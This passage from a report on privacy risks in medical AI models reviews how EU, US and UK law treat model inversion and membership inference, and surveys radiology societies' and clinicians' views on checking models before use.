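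In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, and it would not become personal merely because a later recipient might have such means. Under that wording, a company could more easily argue that a model update is not personal data while the company holds it. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to adopt the change. In June the Swedish inquiry advised the government to wait for the outcome before considering its own rules against re-identification.

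### The AI Act and medical devices

The EU's AI Act, a binding regulation adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs approval from an outside body. This includes most diagnostic software. A fitness tracker that makes no medical claims normally falls outside the category.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have cybersecurity measures that suit the risks. Where appropriate, these must prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "confidentiality attacks". The Act does not define that term, but its preamble gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. Model inversion fits the term equally well. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and because it requires these measures only "where appropriate", manufacturers are left to justify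 their choices.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set them to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which such requirements would apply to them only through further legislation. Meanwhile, manufacturers must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security.

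### Taking a model out of the Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025. From March 2029, researchers and companies will be able to apply for access to many kinds of health data held across the EU. One permitted purpose is training algorithms, including those in medical devices.

Users will have to work inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they cannot freely copy data. This is a legal concept, distinct from the trusted execution environments that protect data inside a processor, although a secure processing environment could use them. Under Article 73, the bodies that grant access must check download requests so that users can take out only non-personal data.

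For a trained model, this rule leads back to the test in Opinion 28/2024. The user can take the model out if it is anonymous, but not if someone could recover patients' data from it. The bodies that review downloads will therefore have to judge models, which is much harder than checking a table for small numbers. They would need to know how the developer trained the model and which attacks it had withstood. Checking only the file type or stated purpose would not catch the compression attack by Li and colleagues.

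The regulation also forbids users from trying to re-identify people, which adds a legal deterrent to the technical checks. Patients can opt out of this reuse of their data, but opting out does not affect permits that authorities have already granted. A model trained under an earlier permit can therefore retain what it learned from the patient's data.

### Device rules and health privacy in the United States

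In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software that names model inversion as a threat. The draft groups it with model stealing, describes attackers who use forged or altered data to infer details from a model or to copy it, and lists privacy breaches among the possible harms. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how their security testing covers such threats and what they do to prevent data leakage.

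The draft was not final at the end of 2025, so a manufacturer should check for a newer version before relying on it. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even when final, but a company that ignores it can expect questions during review.

Binding rules already cover part of the problem. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for security flaws and to provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. These devices include many IoMT products, such as connected insulin pumps. The section does not mention attacks on trained models.

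A different law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers the privacy of patient records. It applies to health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, but usually not to businesses that sell smartwatches directly to consumers. HIPAA's restrictions do not apply to de-identified information, and a hospital can de-identify data in two ways.

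Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, and full-face photographs and comparable images, and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. This rule suits records better than models. A model's parameters contain no visible names or dates, so a hospital could argue that the model meets the standard even if an attack on it would reveal patients' information. The knowledge condition may also discourage testing, since a hospital that finds an exposed patient can no longer say it did not know.

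In the second, a qualified expert determines that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying someone is "very small", taking into account other reasonably available information. This route fits a model much better than the first because the expert can consider membership inference and inversion. The law does not prescribe particular tests. For a model that anyone can download, the anticipated recipients include skilled attackers.

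In January 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed stronger HIPAA security rules and stated in its explanation that the law protects patient information in AI training data and prediction models that a covered organisation maintains. Under this interpretation, training a model on patient information does not automatically remove that information from HIPAA's reach, but the statement gives no method for deciding whether a particular model contains patient information.

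### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's approach to identifiability after leaving the EU, so hospitals there face the same basic question. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national privacy regulator, describes model inversion and membership inference in its guidance on AI. Its example of inversion is the attack on the warfarin model, which it presents as a way to infer the genes of people in the training data. The ICO does not distinguish that risk from what the model reveals about any warfarin patient.

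The ICO's guidance on anonymisation includes a practical test for identifiability, which the EU's opinion lacks. An organisation imagines, or employs, a "motivated intruder" who tries to identify people in the data. The Swedish inquiry describes the intruder as reasonably competent, with no specialist skill in re-identification, and using public sources such as the internet and libraries. The test excludes break-ins and other crimes.

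The test works well for a table of patients with the names removed, but it is easy for a trained model to pass. The attack in the Swedish pilot needed specialist knowledge, so an ordinary motivated intruder would probably fail. The test also leaves out membership inference with a stolen record. A hospital that relied on it alone could class a model as anonymous even though the model would fail the EDPB's assessment.

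The ICO began reviewing its guidance after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. In separate guidance on privacy-enhancing technology, it advises organisations to consider other protections alongside federated learning, as does the Swedish inquiry.

### Which texts bind hospitals and manufacturers?

| Text | Legal force | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Binding now | Anyone who processes personal data, including hospitals and device makers |
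| IMY's report on the pilot | Advice on one project | Nobody directly; a signal to other Swedish hospitals |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Official interpretation | National authorities, when they assess a model |
| EDPB Guidelines 1/2026 | Draft at publication | Nobody yet |
| SOU 2026:44 | Proposals to the Swedish government | Nobody unless the government adopts them |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Makers of high-risk systems |
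| European Health Data Space, Article 73 | Binding, with access rules due from March 2029 | Bodies that grant access to health data |
| Change to the GDPR's definition of personal data | Proposal | Nobody yet |
| Section 524B on device security | Binding now | Makers of internet-capable medical devices sold in the US |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft of January 2025; advisory even when final | Manufacturers preparing an application |
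| HIPAA | Binding now | US care providers, insurers and their contractors |
| ICO guidance | Advisory, under review | UK organisations that want to show compliance |

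## What have clinicians said?

Large radiology societies issued joint statements on AI in 2019 and 2024 that discuss patient privacy mainly in general terms. Individual radiologists and researchers have been more specific. Some want every model checked for leaks before hospitals use it, while others worry that alarm about privacy will hold back useful tools. Attack studies, even those from radiology departments, have mostly used software to judge whether a rebuilt scan is recognisable or still useful for diagnosis.

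### Joint statements by radiology societies

*Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019) summarises the position of seven North American and European organisations, including the American College of Radiology, the European Society of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Patient advocates, lawyers and a philosopher also helped to write it. The paper calls for AI that respects dignity and privacy, and lists informed consent, data protection and data ownership among the main ethical questions.

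In one passage, Geis and colleagues come close to describing model inversion. They want as much openness as possible about how a model reaches its decisions, but they warn that too broad a demand for transparency could "jeopardize privacy by revealing personal data hidden in underlying data sets". They don't explain how that would happen, but later attacks that exploited heat maps give the concern some support.

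Geis and colleagues say more about adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image so that a model gives the wrong answer, than about model inversion, and write that "radiology as a field has no defense against such attacks". An adversarial attack endangers the patient whose scan the model is reading, whereas model inversion exposes the patients whose scans trained it. Geis and colleagues tell anyone responsible for a model to ask how to limit harm from privacy breaches, but they don't suggest a test. Their summary appeared in the same year as the first gradient-matching attack, so it is understandable that they don't discuss federated learning updates, but the warfarin study of model inversion was already five years old.

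Five societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand returned to the subject in a guide for buyers and users, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They call the anonymity of patient data "an important but complex consideration" and list discrimination, higher insurance costs and humiliation as possible harms if anonymity fails. Their discussion of privacy covers consent, ownership and data security, but does not name any attack on a trained model.

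Their list of questions for buyers has the same gap. The questions cover the problem the tool solves, its accuracy on local patients, its effect on radiologists' work and its price. Apart from a general question about risks, none would prompt a hospital to ask whether the model could reveal the people in its training data.

In early 2024 this omission mattered little for the patients of a hospital buying an AI tool. Brady and colleagues note that every AI tool approved up to then was static, so a hospital could not adjust it to local data. Such a tool could expose only patients of the hospitals that supplied its training data. But the US Food and Drug Administration had already drafted guidance that would let manufacturers plan for local tuning and continuous learning. A tool tuned on one hospital's scans could retain information about that hospital's patients, which is a reasonable worry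 for a small hospital because it would contribute few scans. Brady and colleagues discuss tuning as a matter of accuracy and patient safety.

Some of their advice would also move more data out of hospitals. They want radiologists' corrections sent back to the manufacturer to improve the model, and they favour registries that pool performance figures from many hospitals, along with details of the scans and patients. Both measures would help hospitals notice a failing tool, but they would also add places where a combination of ordinary facts could identify someone without model inversion.

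Other clinical papers from these years are similarly general. *Human, All Too Human?* (Coppola, Faggioni and colleagues, 2021), a review led by Italian radiologists, lists consent, data sharing, privacy and security among the ethical and legal issues that AI raises. *Protecting Data Privacy in the Age of AI-Enabled Ophthalmology* (2020) presents federated learning as a way to train on every hospital's data "without risking data breaches from allowing outsider use". That is true of the records, which stay where they are, but it leaves out what the model's parameters can reveal. The paper also suggests that hospitals could share image generators instead of scans, several years before researchers measured how often some generators copy their training images.

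### Calls to check models before use

By 2026, the RSNA's news service was telling radiologists that shared gradients can expose training data. In RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora’s Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, the radiologist Michail Klontzas of the University of Crete argues that privacy protection must cover the models as well as the labels attached to images. He says "any models used in clinical settings need to be rigorously vetted" for privacy risk, and warns radiologists against treating federated learning, differential privacy or encryption as a "panacea".

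Klontzas recommends that hospitals take these steps:

- remove identifying details from the image files and, where possible, from the images themselves;
- share data only under laws such as the GDPR or HIPAA, with ethical approval;
- store and manage the data securely;
- evaluate each model for privacy risks before putting it to use.

A hospital that buys its software can't easily measure the privacy risk to each patient. Knolle and colleagues could do so because they had the training records and trained 200 networks for each dataset. A buyer has neither the records nor the networks, so it would have to ask the manufacturer for the results of such a test. Brady and colleagues want regulators to encourage developers to publish detailed accounts of a model's errors and limitations, and these could include the privacy results.

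The advice is also written for images. Removing a face from a head scan has no equivalent for an ECG, because the rhythm and shape of the heartbeat carry the medical information and can also identify the wearer. A cardiologist who shares a model trained on data from ECG patches would have to rely more on limiting what the model retains.

According to the Technical University of Munich, whose university hospital took part in the Nature study of membership inference, its researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before publishing a model and to strictly control who can use it. Several of these researchers had earlier called it negligent to train models on sensitive medical data without differential privacy.

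Knolle and colleagues do not base their case on rebuilding scans. They describe attacks that use a model's parameters or training updates, or that alter its design, as larger threats than the one they measured, but left them out because the assumptions are "not realistic for careful, practical deployment scenarios". That judgment is fair for a model that patients or doctors can only query through a controlled service, but not for the two chest X-ray models they attacked, which anyone can download, or for a federation without secure aggregation.

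RSNA asks its readers how similar an artificial image can be to a real patient's scan before it compromises that patient's privacy. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*, a 2025 review, attributes copying to duplicate images or captions in training sets and recommends careful curation. It adds that distinctive anatomy in an X-ray might identify someone even after the hospital has removed the name. Removing duplicates should help, but it would probably not be enough for small datasets, given how much copying Dar and colleagues found in them.

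### Fears of too much caution

The clearest argument against alarm comes from a commentary on foundation models, published in npj Digital Medicine in March 2026 and summarised in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*. Its lead author, Rui Santos, is a researcher at the Spross Research Institute in Zurich. Santos and colleagues fear that stressing the risks without a plan to manage them will create "an atmosphere of reflexive distrust", which they think could slow medical research and keep better care from patients, including those whom health systems now serve badly.

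Some clinicians argue that a model that can predict someone's age, sex or ethnicity from a scan has not identified that person, especially in a large group. They also say that linking a scan to a name "is unlikely to occur without deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data".

The distinction between predicting traits and identifying patients is sound, but news accounts of the commentary blur it. AuntMinnie describes a 2025 study in which models predicted demographic traits from retinal images with up to 94% accuracy. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) quotes the commentary, which gives 94% as the highest rate of re-identification. If the quotation is right, the figure concerns re-identification, the more serious risk, and the distinction does not reduce it.

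The second point depends on who the attacker is. A stranger with an unnamed scan would need a large collection of named scans to search, but Packhäuser and colleagues showed that someone who already has one named X-ray of the patient needs much less. A former partner or an employer would also have the deliberate intent that Santos and colleagues consider rare.

The Munich researchers and Santos and colleagues want many of the same protections, and differ mostly in emphasis and timing. Santos and colleagues propose differential privacy designed for foundation models, standard privacy audits, open reporting of risks, and updates to the GDPR, the AI Act and HIPAA. They want developers to build in the safeguards while regulators update the rules, and they consider the remaining risk manageable in the meantime. The Munich researchers want each patient's risk checked before a developer releases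 a model.

AuntMinnie's account gives no example of a project that distrust has stopped. The nearest known case may be the Swedish heart-failure pilot, which apparently went no further after the regulator's advice. The loss of accuracy from caution is easier to see. Li Xiong, a computer scientist at Emory University, told RSNA that privacy protection has to preserve a model's usefulness for subtle findings, rare conditions and under-represented groups, not just its average accuracy. The German X-ray study supports this concern for harder findings and for the oldest patients.

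*Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation*, a 2023 review for imaging professionals in Europe, says that patients and staff need ethical safeguards, but that these should not become bureaucratic hurdles to developing AI and bringing it into use quickly. It reports that European radiographers' representatives hold similar views.

Others regard the privacy problem as largely solved. *Real-World Imaging Data*, published in July 2026, credits federated learning with overcoming the privacy barriers that normally keep hospitals from pooling scans of rare brain cancers. It describes the remaining hurdles as mainly practical, such as computing power and consistent data preparation. Its examples are FeTS and EXAM; in EXAM, 20 sites trained a model to predict how COVID-19 patients would fare. These projects show that hospitals can train models together on a large scale,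 but neither example includes a test of what the model updates revealed. The X-ray simulation by Hatamizadeh and colleagues better supports this optimism.

Practising radiologists may have more immediate worries than model inversion. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents gave extra workload as a main reason for not planning to buy AI tools. Another major concern was that the tools would perform worse than advertised. A large majority of respondents did not regularly check the accuracy of AI they already used. A department that does not check accuracy, which affects its patients every day, is unlikely to test for model inversion without outside help.

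### Who judges a rebuilt scan?

Members of clinical departments have helped research these attacks. Subbanna, Wilms and colleagues (2021) attacked two networks that outline brain structures, trained on a public set of 40 brain MRI scans (*An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image...*). All of them worked in the University of Calgary's radiology department, but they scored the reconstructions with numerical measures. The radiology-report study by Parampottupadam and colleagues included members of a radiation oncology department in Heidelberg and used exact matches and automatic measures of overlapping text.

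Numerical scores are easy to compute and repeat, but they can't show whether a scan is recognisable. The MedLeak evaluation came closer to a clinical test by running the recovered X-rays through a model that detects COVID-19, which shows whether signs of one disease survived. A radiologist might also notice a pacemaker or an old fracture, which could help someone who knows the patient recognise whose scan it is.

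Radiologists have judged artificial scans, though for a different purpose. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, researchers showed them 100 images, some real and some generated, and asked which were real, a test in which guessing would be right half the time.

| Images | Size in pixels | Radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 128 × 128 | No better than guessing |
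| Brain CT | 128 × 128 | No better than guessing |
| Brain CT | 256 × 256 | 53% |
| Chest X-rays | 512 × 512 | 71% |

The radiologists did better on the large X-rays partly because the generator left visible flaws in them. If trained specialists can't tell a generated scan from a real one at low resolution, an attacker using a learned prior can't expect to check a reconstruction by eye. The test did not measure whether any generated image resembled a particular person in the training data.

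The experts in the study by Aydin and colleagues did make that comparison, but they had the original scans beside them, which an attacker would not have. They also judged images that a generator had produced unprompted, rather than images rebuilt from a hospital's model update.

In a reader study of model inversion, researchers could show radiologists a reconstruction with ten real scans, including the one it came from, and ask them to pick the match. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The radiologists would then repeat the task with images the attacker's generator had made without the model update. If they chose correctly 40% of the time with the update and 12% without it, the update would account for the difference. A second group could write a short report on each reconstruction, and the researchers would compare it with the patient's original report. The two tests could give different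 results, because a reconstruction might preserve the shape of someone's ribs but lose the small nodule that brought them to hospital.
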